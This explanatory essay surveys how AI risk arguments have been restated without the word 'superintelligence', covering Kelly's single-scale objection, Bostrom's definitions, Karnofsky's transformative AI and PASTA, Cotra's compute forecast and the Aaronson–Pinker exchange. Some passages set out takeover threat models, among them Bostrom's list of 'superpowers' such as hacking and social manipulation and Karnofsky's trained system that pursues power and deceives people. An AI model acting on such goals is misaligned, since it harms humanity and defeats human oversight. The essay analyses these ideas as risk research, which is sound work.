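# Stating AI risk without the word "superintelligence": the main restatements and how critics answered them

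## The objection that intelligence is not one scale

Superintelligence is a hypothetical machine mind that far outperforms people at nearly every kind of intellectual work. Since the 1960s, mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that engineers may one day build such a machine, that nobody may be able to control it, and that humanity could lose control of its future as a result. Critics have challenged many parts of this argument, and they often object to the word "superintelligence" itself. In what is called the single-scale objection, they say that calling a machine "far smarter than humans" seems to presuppose a single scale of intelligence on which every mind can be ranked, and they deny that such a scale exists.

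Many people who worry about AI came to avoid the word "superintelligence". They restated the danger as a claim about power, AI's effects on the world, large numbers of machines working together, the tasks machines can finish, or particular abilities such as help with biological weapons. The objection that intelligence is not one scale is several objections that people tend to make together, and whether a restatement avoids it depends on which of them is meant.

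### Good's argument and Bostrom's definition

The reasoning goes back to a 1965 article by I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking team. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is intellectual work, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave people far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make. Quotations often omit the rest of that sentence, which, as reproduced on the reading site Bookmate, adds the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

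Good's definition requires a machine to outperform people at every intellectual activity, so it does not need a single score for intelligence. The intelligence explosion requires the machine to be better at only one of these activities, machine design. Good also thought machines and people had different strengths. In a remark quoted on organism.earth, Good credited machines with greater speed and accuracy at routine calculation, and people with greater imagination.

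The philosopher Nick Bostrom made "superintelligence" the standard term. In 1997, he applied it to an intellect much smarter than the best human brains "in practically every field", including social skills, according to an Alignment Forum encyclopedia entry by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala. Most people now use the definition from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*: a mind that does far better than humans "in virtually all domains of interest". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes this definition before criticising the picture of AI progress that accompanies it.

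Bostrom then distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which an online reading group summarised in its notes *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It does best on jobs that split into parallel parts, and adding members or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot. The forms differ in what each does well directly, but Bostrom thought any of them could eventually build the others, so their "indirect reach" is the same.

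The single-scale objection applies much more to claims about the quality of minds than to claims about their speed or number. "Ten times as fast" and "ten times as many" have plain meanings. But the reading group concedes in its notes that it is not obvious how to multiply the *quality* of a mind by some factor, because there are different ways to improve it.

### The line Bostrom drew

The best-known version of the objection is Kevin Kelly's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium in 2017. Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired* magazine, accused Bostrom of drawing intelligence as "a literal, single-dimension, linear graph of increasing amplitude", with a small animal at one end and a genius at the other, as if intelligence could be measured like loudness, in decibels.

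This is a fair description of the drawing. *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Haas, 2015) transcribes part of a talk in which Bostrom starts AI at zero and moves it up through the mouse, the chimpanzee and the village idiot and, a few moments later, past the physicist Ed Witten. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had used much the same picture in lectures. The diagram in Read the Sequences' *My Childhood Role Model* is a horizontal line with a mouse, a chimp, a village idiot and Einstein bunched near the left end and a long empty stretch to the right. In a 2017 essay on The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel considered the version printed in Bostrom's book the point where believers and doubters begin to disagree.

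Bostrom also describes machines overtaking people as movement along a single scale. In the passages that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, AI begins below the human baseline, reaches parity with it, later reaches parity with all of humanity combined, and ends as "strong superintelligence". Bostrom's 2014 claim that the best AI was far below the baseline "on any reasonable metric" doesn't need a single scale, because it holds however one weighs the different abilities. But two reasonable metrics can put parity years apart, so "the day machines reach human level" has no definite date until somebody chooses between them.

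Other parts of the book fit Kelly's portrait badly. Bostrom allowed that AI systems might have skill profiles very unlike ours and, according to the notes *Superintelligence 8*, listed six separate "superpowers" that would matter to a machine trying to take control: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. A blogger's summary of the same chapter, also titled *Superintelligence* (2020), discusses a machine with an IQ of 6,455 and quotes Bostrom's warning that it might just answer test questions with "superhuman efficiency but not much else". Bostrom also left open how smart a mind can get, rather than claiming that intelligence has no ceiling. He used the line to describe machines overtaking humans but left it out of his definition. A reader could easily miss the difference, and the forum essay *Critique of Superintelligence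 Part 1* names the book's neglect of what intelligence is as the biggest problem with its argument.

### Kelly's case, in four claims

Kelly set five "heresies" against five assumptions behind the fear of a superhuman AI. One of them, that cost will limit the copying of human thought into other materials, matters little here. The rest come to four claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false:

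- Minds have no single ranking.
- Abilities do not extend without limit.
- Skill in one field does not carry over to others.
- Intelligence is not power.

Kelly argues that nobody can rank a gorilla, a dolphin, an octopus, a squirrel and other animals by intelligence. A squirrel remembers for years where it left several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it also has abilities much weaker than ours. Zoologists have many measures for different kinds of cognition but no common one. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase and that AI systems will be different from us, or "extra-human", rather than superior to us.

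The claim about limits is the weakest of the four. Kelly reasons that no other physical quantity is infinite, so intelligence must have a maximum, and he asks what evidence there is that humans are not already at it. But a maximum far above human intelligence would not be reassuring. A commenter on Hoel's essay pointed out that machines can be very fast by human standards even though nothing can exceed the speed of light. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, thought it unlikely on the face of it that human thinking comes anywhere near what physics permits. Kelly adds that AI systems "are not getting twice as smart every 3 years", which seems inconsistent with his view that intelligence has no measure.

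On whether ability carries over between fields, Kelly argues that even human minds are not general-purpose, because they evolved to keep one species alive on one planet. Kelly adds that engineers cannot optimise everything at once, so a do-everything mind will lose to specialists at each job, as a Swiss Army knife does to proper tools. Bostrom's indirect reach is a possible answer, since a machine that was good only at AI research might use that skill to build itself the social skills it lacked. The evidence has changed more on this claim than on the others. Hoel made much the same argument as Kelly in a 2017 essay, but later added a note to it on The Intrinsic Perspective. The note concedes that single systems now do very well across many tasks without switching between specialised modules, and that human-equivalent "general" AI is likely within Hoel's lifetime. Hoel still thinks true superintelligence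 is impossible.

Kelly calls the claim about power "thinkism", the mistake of supposing that only a shortage of thought holds progress back. Nobody will cure cancer just by reading and thinking about every paper on it, he argues, because the cure also requires experiments, which are limited by how fast cells metabolise. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider to learn anything new about particles. Kelly grants that AI will speed up discovery considerably, so the disagreement is over how much. His argument also illustrates a broader distinction between what a system can do when asked and what it has the access and resources to bring about.

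The psychologist Steven Pinker has made a version of the same objection. Kelly's conclusion is milder than the essay's title. Kelly writes that the chance of a superhuman AI is "greater than zero" and that engineers should try to build AI with values that match ours, but that a remote possibility should not govern science and policy.

### Strange intelligence

Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, make the argument that Kelly only hints at with his animal exercise. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are enormously many goals and environments, and a system can do well with some and badly with others. To get a single number, one would sort all tasks into types, give each type a weight, score the system on each and combine the results. But if one model built this way gives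 a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be another, about as plausible, that gives a very different number. On their account, far too many such scales are possible, and nothing in the world determines which is right.

Making sense of a cluttered room, grasping a cup and noticing that a friend is upset all take intelligence, and a single scale would have to weigh these abilities against solving verbal puzzles. A real general ability underlying all performance would settle how to weigh them, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that there is one. IQ tests do not help much with machines. At best, their scores track broader abilities only in humans (psychologists call the shared element in human test scores the general factor), and language models can beat the human average on such tests without having the other abilities that usually come with a high score in a person.

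Part of this argument depends on an empirical question. The pair write that reducing intelligence to one number loses a great deal of information to the extent that the different abilities are weakly correlated. If abilities in AI systems rose and fell together, most reasonable weightings would rank the systems in the same order, and the arbitrary choice of weighting would be harmless. Economists also learn from price indexes, even though somebody chose the basket of goods.

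Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's description of "savant" systems, machines that far exceed humans at some things and fall far below them at others. Her examples are chatbots of the ChatGPT and Llama 2 generation, which already surpassed people in several ways but stumbled on tasks such as counting. Making them match an ordinary person would require weakening some abilities and improving others. Such systems don't fit the usual story, in which AI progresses from narrow skills to human level and then to superintelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that intelligence is unlike a mountain, where two hikers can pass the three-quarter mark on different paths, because it has no well-defined summit and no three-quarter mark. If intelligence did lie on one line, a system on its way past humans would have to equal them at some point, though perhaps with a different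 mix of strengths.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the kind of AI they expect "strange intelligence", and the idea does not support the view that AI is harmless. Schneider warns that anyone waiting for a machine that acts just like us as a sign that superintelligence is near may be caught off guard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel add that a ridiculous mistake does not show that a system is stupid, any more than optical illusions show that humans are. Sceptics who cite chatbot blunders and enthusiasts who cite IQ scores both assume that intelligence is a single scale.

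### Different views of intelligence, different fears

Kelly uses the denial of a single scale to play down the danger, whereas Schneider's warning points the other way. In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) nonetheless find a pattern in the literature. Their "realists" hold that intelligence is one universal capacity that systems have to different degrees. Their "pluralists" hold that it is many capacities, each tied to a kind of agent in a kind of environment, with no common measure. A desert ant, for example, gets home by adding up the distances and directions it has walked, a method that works on featureless sand but would fail badly in a forest. A realist sees ants and people solving the same problem, route planning, by different means, while a pluralist thinks the observer made up the idea that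 the problem is the same.

Each view of intelligence leads to different fears about AI. Realists think general intelligence is a quantity, and that if machines keep gaining it, they will one day surpass people in every field and pursue their goals in all of them. Realists therefore worry about superintelligent agents, look for alignment methods that work everywhere, and favour regulation triggered by general capability. Pluralists worry about the harm particular systems do in particular settings, such as biased algorithms in criminal justice, lost jobs and misinformation, and they prefer rules for each application, modelled on the EU AI Act.

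This comes from reading papers rather than polling researchers, and Oldenburg and colleagues allow for plenty of mixed positions. The link is also logically weak, since Chilson and Schwitzgebel are clearly pluralists and still take the prospect of very capable, hard-to-read machines seriously. Oldenburg and colleagues also raise a difficulty for pluralists. If every cognitive strategy that works in its niche counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything, and other properties become more useful to study. They suggest danger to other agents as one such property. A pluralist who took up that suggestion would already have part of a restated AI risk argument.

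### Winning every task

Defenders of Bostrom can first reply that his definition of superintelligence requires a machine to beat humans in virtually all domains, without requiring anyone to combine its results into a single score.

To see why that matters, take the best-known formula that does add them. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure the intelligence of an agent $\pi$ as

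$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} w_\mu V_\mu^\pi$$

where $E$ is the set of environments, $V_\mu^\pi$ is how well the agent does in environment $\mu$, and $w_\mu$ is the weight of that environment. All the mischief is in the weights. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments, and Hoel points out that Einstein would score rather low on such a scale, because most possible problems are things like spotting two matching pixels on a screen.

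Now shrink the set to three tasks, with invented scores out of 100:

| System | Mathematics | Persuasion | Lab work | Equal weights | Weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 30 | 60 | 72 |
| B | 50 | 70 | 75 | 65 | 59 |
| C | 95 | 75 | 85 | 85 | 89 |

There is no fact about whether A or B is more intelligent. B leads by 5 points with equal weights, but A leads by 13 if mathematics counts three times as much as each of the others. Kelly, Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe this situation.

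System C beats B by 45 points in mathematics, 5 in persuasion and 10 in lab work, so its lead in any weighted total is $45w_1 + 5w_2 + 10w_3$. If the weights are not negative and sum to 1, that lead is at least 5. C dominates B, meaning that it is better at every task in the set. We can establish this without scores that are comparable between tasks, as long as we know which system is better at each task.

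*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, used this reply against Kelly. Playing centre field in baseball takes running, throwing, hitting and several other skills, and every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at it than the post's writer because they are far better at each skill. So "smarter than humans" can be meaningful even if intelligence has many dimensions. The post adds that machines would then pass us gradually, in one dimension after another, rather than on a single day.

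Dominance answers the charge of meaninglessness, but it has two weaknesses. First, as a commenter under the CITP post noted, everybody knows roughly what skills centre field involves, but nobody has an agreed list for intelligence. Second, the word "virtually" in Bostrom's definition allows a system to lose at some tasks. If C's lab score were 65 instead of 85, B would win that task by 10 points. C would still lead comfortably on equal weights, but if the other two tasks shared the remaining weight equally, B would overtake it once lab work counted for more than five sevenths of the total. A near-dominant system wins under most weightings and loses under some, and whether those few matter depends on which task it loses. Losing at remembering acorns would not matter, but losing at handling physical equipment might matter a great deal if the machine had to run its own power stations.

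### Whether dominance will ever come

Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense is conceivable, but they expect never to see one. They argue that data and optimisation have limits and that AI's architecture is fundamentally different from the brain's, so AI is highly unlikely to reproduce every human capacity. As long as the architectures differ, they argue, humans will probably remain better at some things, even if machines become extremely good at the kinds of task professors pride themselves on. They give the examples of manual dexterity and reliably interpreting everyday scenes, which humans find easy and machines do badly.

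This is a fairly soft forecast. Two systems with different architectures will probably fail in different places, but that doesn't imply a minimum failure rate for the stronger one. Hoel tried to make a stronger argument from the "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready, which show that an algorithm that does better than another on one class of problems does worse across the rest. Hoel asks the reader to picture an organism fitter than every living thing in every environment, tougher than a tardigrade and a better hunter than a pack of orcas. Such a creature can be defined, but nobody could build it. But the theorems, as Hoel admits, cover all possible problems regardless of how likely each is to arise, while Bostrom's definition covers only "domains of interest". One of Hoel's commenters replied that humans outdo lizards at a huge range of problems, and no theorem prevented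 that.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied to Kelly in the 2019 book *Human Compatible* and in an article drawn from it, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He says a machine could exceed humans in all relevant dimensions, but he thinks the dispute over dominance can be left open because his argument does not need a claim that strong. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees, and "smarter than a chimpanzee" means nothing. Russell calls this "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees, which survive because humans allow it.

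Kelly could accept most of this, since he refuses to rank a gorilla against a dolphin and would probably also refuse to rank a human against a chimpanzee. But the example does show that "there is nothing to fear" doesn't follow from "there is no ranking", because humans came to control the fate of chimpanzees without beating them at everything. It doesn't show which advantages gave humans that control, and not every advantage would have. Squirrels are better than us at remembering acorns, but this hasn't given them control over other species. To apply the example to AI, Russell would have to say which human abilities mattered and why we should expect a machine with uneven strengths to have them.

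David Chalmers had already sketched how Good's argument for an intelligence explosion might work using only selected capacities. He replaces "intelligence" with any self-amplifying capacity, meaning one where a system that has more of it can create systems with still more. He then argues that other capacities we care about will also increase if they are sufficiently correlated with it. This version doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, but it does depend on that correlation.

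### Three verdicts on a restatement

Chalmers's version shows how much an argument can depend on the replacement for one word, and every other restatement can be tested the same way. A restatement *answers* the objection if it needs no single scale and still supports the conclusion that AI could take control from humanity. It *changes the subject* if it avoids the scale but supports only some other conclusion, such as that AI will upend the labour market. That conclusion may be true and important, but it is not what Good or Bostrom was arguing. A restatement *re-imports the scale* if the argument still depends on ranking minds from less to more intelligent, even under a new name. A rough way to tell is to strike out every "smarter", "more capable" and "more advanced" that does not come with a list of tasks, and see whether the conclusion still follows.

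## Transformative AI: defining the danger by its effects

Dangerous AI can be defined by its effects on the world, without reference to minds. Holden Karnofsky (2016) did this in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He defined "transformative AI" as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* entry notes that this term refers to effects, while "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI, a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can) refer to abilities.

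### Three ways to qualify

Karnofsky was comparing causes for a funder to support. He asked whether each cause could rival the most significant developments in history, and he thought that most could not but that AI might. Developments on that scale are rare, but the agricultural and industrial revolutions both happened within the last 10,000 years or so.

Because "comparable to the industrial revolution" leaves so much to judgment, he added a more detailed definition. AI counts as transformative if it meets at least one of these conditions:

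- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people eventually credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or earned more than half of its wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour.
- It is itself the main driver, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

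Karnofsky set the older terms aside because they require too wide a range of abilities. A system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technology enormously while lacking many ordinary human abilities. He wanted to include such systems because their risks and benefits could differ from those of a superintelligence and still deserve attention. He also thought there were many paths to transformative AI, some of which might not require most of the brain's functions. The definition also avoids questions of consciousness and emotion.

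The strange, uneven machines that Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect could therefore be transformative without reaching "human level". Only the condition about jobs resembles a score, since it adds up very different kinds of work. But it weights that work by headcount and wages, which anyone can look up, and using those weights doesn't imply that better-paid work takes more intelligence.

### PASTA

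In 2021, Karnofsky narrowed the idea to what he called a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, or PASTA. PASTA is one AI system, or many working together, that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. He thought the debate over AGI raised issues his argument didn't need to settle, because something narrower would be enough to make this the most important century in history.

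The reasoning starts from a bottleneck. Computers already help with research, but people still do part of the work, and the number of people grows slowly. If AI could do the human part, including the work of designing and building more AI, then new ideas would produce more AI researchers, who would produce more ideas. (How much copies alone could achieve is a separate argument.)

Karnofsky also explained how PASTA could be dangerous, a subject he had deliberately left out of the 2016 post. Developers train modern AI largely by trial and error, rewarding results without knowing much about what goes on inside. A system that earned rewards whenever it gained control of more electric power might start to pursue electric power for its own sake. If it could also deceive people, break into critical computer systems or design weapons, it might succeed. The argument relies on particular abilities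 like these and doesn't require a measure of the system's overall intelligence.

The definition is weakest at the word "all". In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky asked what would happen if AI could automate only 99% of what research requires. Suppose the steps of a project must follow one another, and AI makes a share $p$ of the work instantaneous while the rest takes as long as before. The project then goes at most $1/(1-p)$ times faster, which is tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%. Even a tenfold speedup would be dramatic, but $p$ has to be a share of time rather than of tasks. Kelly's complaint about cancer research applies here, because if most of the time is spent waiting for cells to grow, automating every human job in the laboratory will save little time. Automation could also rise from 90% to 99% over many years, with no sudden jump in growth.

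### From the brain to a date

In a 2020 draft report known as "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. She needed a sharper definition for this, and on AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) she defined it as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster. The growth rate of world output rose about tenfold across the industrial revolution, from roughly 0.1% a year before 1700 to 1% after 1850. A similar jump today would take it from 2–3% to 20–30% a year, and the world economy would double in four years or less.

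The obvious way to forecast this would be to draw a chart of how capable AI systems are and extend the line. Karnofsky rejected that in his 2021 series because he could find no vertical axis that experts would not fiercely dispute, which comes close to conceding the single-scale objection. Cotra's method puts computation on the axis instead, measured in FLOPs, the basic arithmetic operations a computer performs. *Biological Anchors*, an early summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, sets out the first steps, and the whole procedure runs roughly as follows:

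1. Estimate how much computation a human brain does as it works.
2. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a neural network that does the same amount, using today's methods.
3. Lower that figure year by year as better algorithms make training more efficient.
4. Project how much computation developers will be able to buy, given falling prices and rising budgets.
5. Find the year in which the supply meets the requirement.

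Nobody knew the right figure for the second step, so Cotra used several "anchors". She assumed for some that the network would have to learn tasks lasting seconds, and for others tasks lasting far longer. She based another on all the computation done by animal brains during evolution. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she spread 90% of her probability across the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

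A stripped-down version shows what the date depends on. If developers have computation $C_{\text{now}}$, need $C_{\text{need}}$, and multiply their effective supply by $g$ every year, the wait in years is

$$t = \frac{\log(C_{\text{need}}/C_{\text{now}})}{\log g}$$

"Effective" here means that a better algorithm counts as extra computation. If the gap in 2020 was a factor of a trillion, closing it would take about 22 years at $g = 3.6$ and under 12 years at $g = 10.7$.

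Those two growth rates come from Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), and the difference between them is his main explanation for what went wrong with Cotra's forecast. Her central estimate fell in the 2050s, while Alexander puts current forecasts of AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s. She predicted spending and chip prices fairly well, but she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and the real figure was nearer 200%. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative system, and said she had spent less time on this number than on any other. When John Crox put measured growth rates into a 2023 successor to her model, it gave a date of 2030.

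*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the problem went beyond one bad number. Multiplying rough guesses works when each guess is off by a factor of two or so, but fails when a guess has no connection to the thing estimated. More than 90% of the computation in the evolutionary anchor came from nematode worms, which have no obvious bearing on how hard it is to build AI. Alexander answers that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that the most plausible one gives nearly the same date by itself. This justifies the arithmetic but also suggests that the other anchors contributed little. Informal judgment did better in at least one case. In 2017, eight people connected with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute wrote down their own AGI forecasts, and the median was 2034.

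The forecast may not have failed by its own definition, however. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025) called Cotra's estimates "facially absurd". Matthew Barnett replied that they concerned a tenfold acceleration in growth, not AGI. By that standard, he still thought a date around 2050 was reasonable and put his own median at about 2045. The reply is fair, since Alexander's review treats the report as a forecast of AGI. Alexander's earlier summary had added that transformative AI would probably have to be "about as smart as humans", which brings back the comparison with humans that Karnofsky had tried to avoid.

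The gap between the two standards was wide in 2026. Wiblin's podcast *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, reports that the best models often finish programming work that would take a person 12 to 24 hours. Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May, a very large sum for a young company but well under 0.1% of world output. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her January forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative. Someone could think her 2020 report predicted AI's capabilities far too late but was roughly right about when growth will take off.

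### Is computation a single scale?

Raw computation is certainly a scale, and a harmless one, because a FLOP is a unit of input and using it doesn't require assuming that it measures intelligence. But the forecast depends on more than a measure of input, since it puts brains and neural networks on the same scale and marks a point beyond which a network will be able to transform the economy. This resembles Bostrom's line from mouse to Einstein, with numbers of operations as the labels.

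Another problem with "effective" computation is that it depends on the task. A new algorithm might be worth a great deal of extra computation in mathematics and very little in judging the mood of a room. Alexander reports that the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies by a factor of about ten between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the improvements, and hard ones. A single figure for all tasks has to weight them somehow, and the single-scale objection is about those weights.

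The scale could still be useful if abilities tend to improve together as computation grows. Karnofsky's 2016 forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years relied partly on the possibility that a few general methods would bring rapid progress across many kinds of work, which he called an open question. Deep learning has since largely developed in that direction. Forecasters also still use the scale. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a model that estimates how much effective computation is needed for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This target concerns one company's choices in one line of work, and is much easier to recognise than a mind that has surpassed human level.

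### How big is transformative?

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022) examined four published definitions of transformative AI, including Karnofsky's, and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. Comparing AI with the industrial revolution is not very informative unless the measure is specified. By total economic growth, for example, the computer age has already surpassed the industrial revolution. The world economy roughly tripled between 1760 and 1840, by some estimates, and grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020.

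Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" had led them to think of a much smaller change. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history and found that the change after the industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death and both world wars.

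Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's remedy was to split the term "transformative AI" into levels. At every level, the change has to be practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the knowledge and resources available. The levels differ in how extreme the change is and how much of life it affects.

| Level | Potential change | Historical parallel | Possible AI example |
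|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Irreversible change in one domain | Nuclear weapons and warfare | Mass surveillance, drone swarms |
| Transformative | Irreversible change in most important parts of life | Electricity | Practical language interfaces |
| Radically transformative | As above, with radical changes in measures of human progress and well-being | Agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together do most economically relevant tasks |

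The ladder makes conversations about AI's impact clearer, but it measures the size of a change rather than its danger. Electricity ranks above nuclear weapons, although only nuclear weapons gave anyone the means to destroy a civilisation within hours. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone acknowledge that surveillance or autonomous weapons could have much wider effects than their rank suggests if they led to entrenched dictatorship or war between great powers. The lower levels also wouldn't necessarily come first and serve as a warning.

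### Recognising it beforehand

The levels refer to a technology's *potential* because nobody can be certain of its effects in advance. This uncertainty is a much bigger problem for lawmakers than for forecasters. TsviBT's *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (2024) asked which difficulties, including that of defining AGI, would make a ban unworkable. The lack of a precise definition may not, since courts regularly work with fuzzy ones.

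In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025), the lawyer Katalina Hernandez replied to campaigners who define AGI as whatever AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction. Hernandez objected that a rule defined by its outcome cannot take effect until the outcome has happened, and extinction would leave nobody to enforce it. Courts can tolerate an occasional mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but a single mistake might permanently defeat a ban on AGI. Companies would also get as close as they could to a vague legal limit, much as multinationals avoid tax while stopping just short of evasion.

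She pointed to nuclear agreements, which set limits on precursors such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. As illustrations for AI, she suggested thresholds for abilities such as replicating without human help, acquiring resources or systematically deceiving people.

The objection is slightly too strong. "Could lead to extinction" is a claim about risk, and a regulator can act on a risk before anything happens. But the regulator would need evidence of the risk, and much of that evidence would concern what the system can do, so the regulator would still have to assess its abilities. Parts of Karnofsky's detailed definition have the same problem. An inspector could in principle test whether AI can do most of the jobs of 2016 at a competitive price, but would have to wait to learn whether people credit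 a technology with driving a new industrial revolution.

### Importance without danger

A change as large as the industrial revolution need not end humanity's control over the future. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may be transformative but still call it a "normal technology", like electricity and the internet. They reject the idea that AI will escape human control, for reasons that concern power more than intelligence. Their position is consistent, so the argument for AI risk needs more than the claim that AI will be transformative.

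Karnofsky and Muehlhauser could fairly reply that they never meant the term "transformative AI" to show that AI is dangerous. Muehlhauser used it to define what Open Philanthropy's AI programme was for, and Karnofsky's post left discussion of the risks for later. A funder choosing between causes has good reason to ask how much is at stake before asking what might go wrong. The problem arises when people speak of "risk from transformative AI", as Cotra did on AXRP, and a listener takes the size of the change as evidence of the danger.

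The definition of transformative AI needs no single scale, but it supports only the conclusion that AI could matter enormously, not that AI could take control from humanity. Cotra's forecast reintroduces a scale, effective computation, but without it the argument would lose its date and keep its main idea. PASTA comes closest to answering the objection because Karnofsky combined it with a list of abilities and a reason to expect unwanted goals. Whether machines with those abilities and goals could defeat humanity depends on how much power they would have, which the definition of PASTA does not specify.

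## Aaronson's sped-up Einstein and Pinker's reply

Karnofsky avoided the dispute over intelligence by defining AI through its effects. In June 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson instead kept the idea of a superintelligent mind, but described it as Einstein sped up by a specific factor. He put this to Steven Pinker, who had long rejected the idea of superintelligence, and Pinker replied at length.

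### As many intelligences as goals

The first round, in Aaronson's *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, opens with Pinker's essay on GPT-3, which was then OpenAI's leading language model. People were asking whether larger versions would lead to artificial general intelligence. Pinker thought the question was ill-conceived because he considered the concept of general intelligence meaningless. He found most accounts of it either circular ("smarter than humans in every way") or mystical (a power to solve any problem).

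Pinker defines intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment, much as Chilson and Schwitzgebel do. A basketball strategy that is intelligent for a team trying to win is stupid for a team trying to lose, and one that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. He argues that a system's goals have to come from outside it and that no physical system can foresee everything around it. Pinker concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He expects no superintelligence, "just better and better gadgets", and sees no reason to care whether the best automated driver could also babysit well.

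The conclusion doesn't quite follow. Andrew Gauthier, a commenter on the post, pointed out that Pinker had moved from a claim about strategies to a claim about the system that produces them. One player can work out how to win under both sets of rules, and can also drive a car and empty a dishwasher. There may be countless intelligent strategies, but a single mind can come up with good ones for a great many goals. How many goals a machine could handle is an empirical question.

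### A thousand years in one

Aaronson conceded that he had no principled definition of general intelligence, let alone of superintelligence. He instead gave the example of an AI that says whatever Albert Einstein would say in a given situation, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours and general relativity a few days later. (At that speed, a year of thinking takes just under nine hours, and the decade between the two theories takes less than four days.) In a year it would have all the thoughts Einstein would have had in a millennium at his peak.

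The example assumes little more than that the brain works by computation. If it does, a computer could in principle simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron, and a faster computer could run the simulation faster. Aaronson didn't expect anyone to build AI this way. He wanted one case that almost everybody would call superintelligent, so that the only remaining question would be whether engineers could achieve it. He then added sped-up versions of John von Neumann, Srinivasa Ramanujan, Jane Austen and Pinker himself, all able to work together. He thought they would quickly become the main intellectual force on Earth and leave the original humans little to do but understand and carry out their ideas.

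Aaronson's argument doesn't require a single scale of intelligence. He keeps the quality of Einstein's mind fixed and multiplies only its speed, so he doesn't have to say how much smarter Einstein was than anyone else.

### Pinker's objections to speed

Pinker replied that AI was not heading towards a simulated Einstein. Einstein thought by visualising physical situations and manipulating equations, whereas engineers would train a network on billions of solved physics problems and hope that it learned the patterns. He added that current systems also learned differently from people, since GPT-3 had needed the equivalent of about 10,000 years of continuous speech to learn language, which children learn quite well in three years. This is true but beside the point, because Aaronson had offered the simulation only to show that superintelligence was possible.

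Pinker also observed that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein was a poor guide to quantum physics, and in the early 1950s he declared that only a world government could save mankind from destroying itself. Pinker added that a sped-up Bertrand Russell would need only nanoseconds to propose bombing the Soviet Union unless it submitted to such a government. This is a better objection, because Bostrom's definition requires superiority in virtually all domains and a fast Einstein would fall short. But it matters less to the argument about danger because, as another commenter, Joshua Zelinsky, noted, a machine could wipe people out without understanding their politics well.

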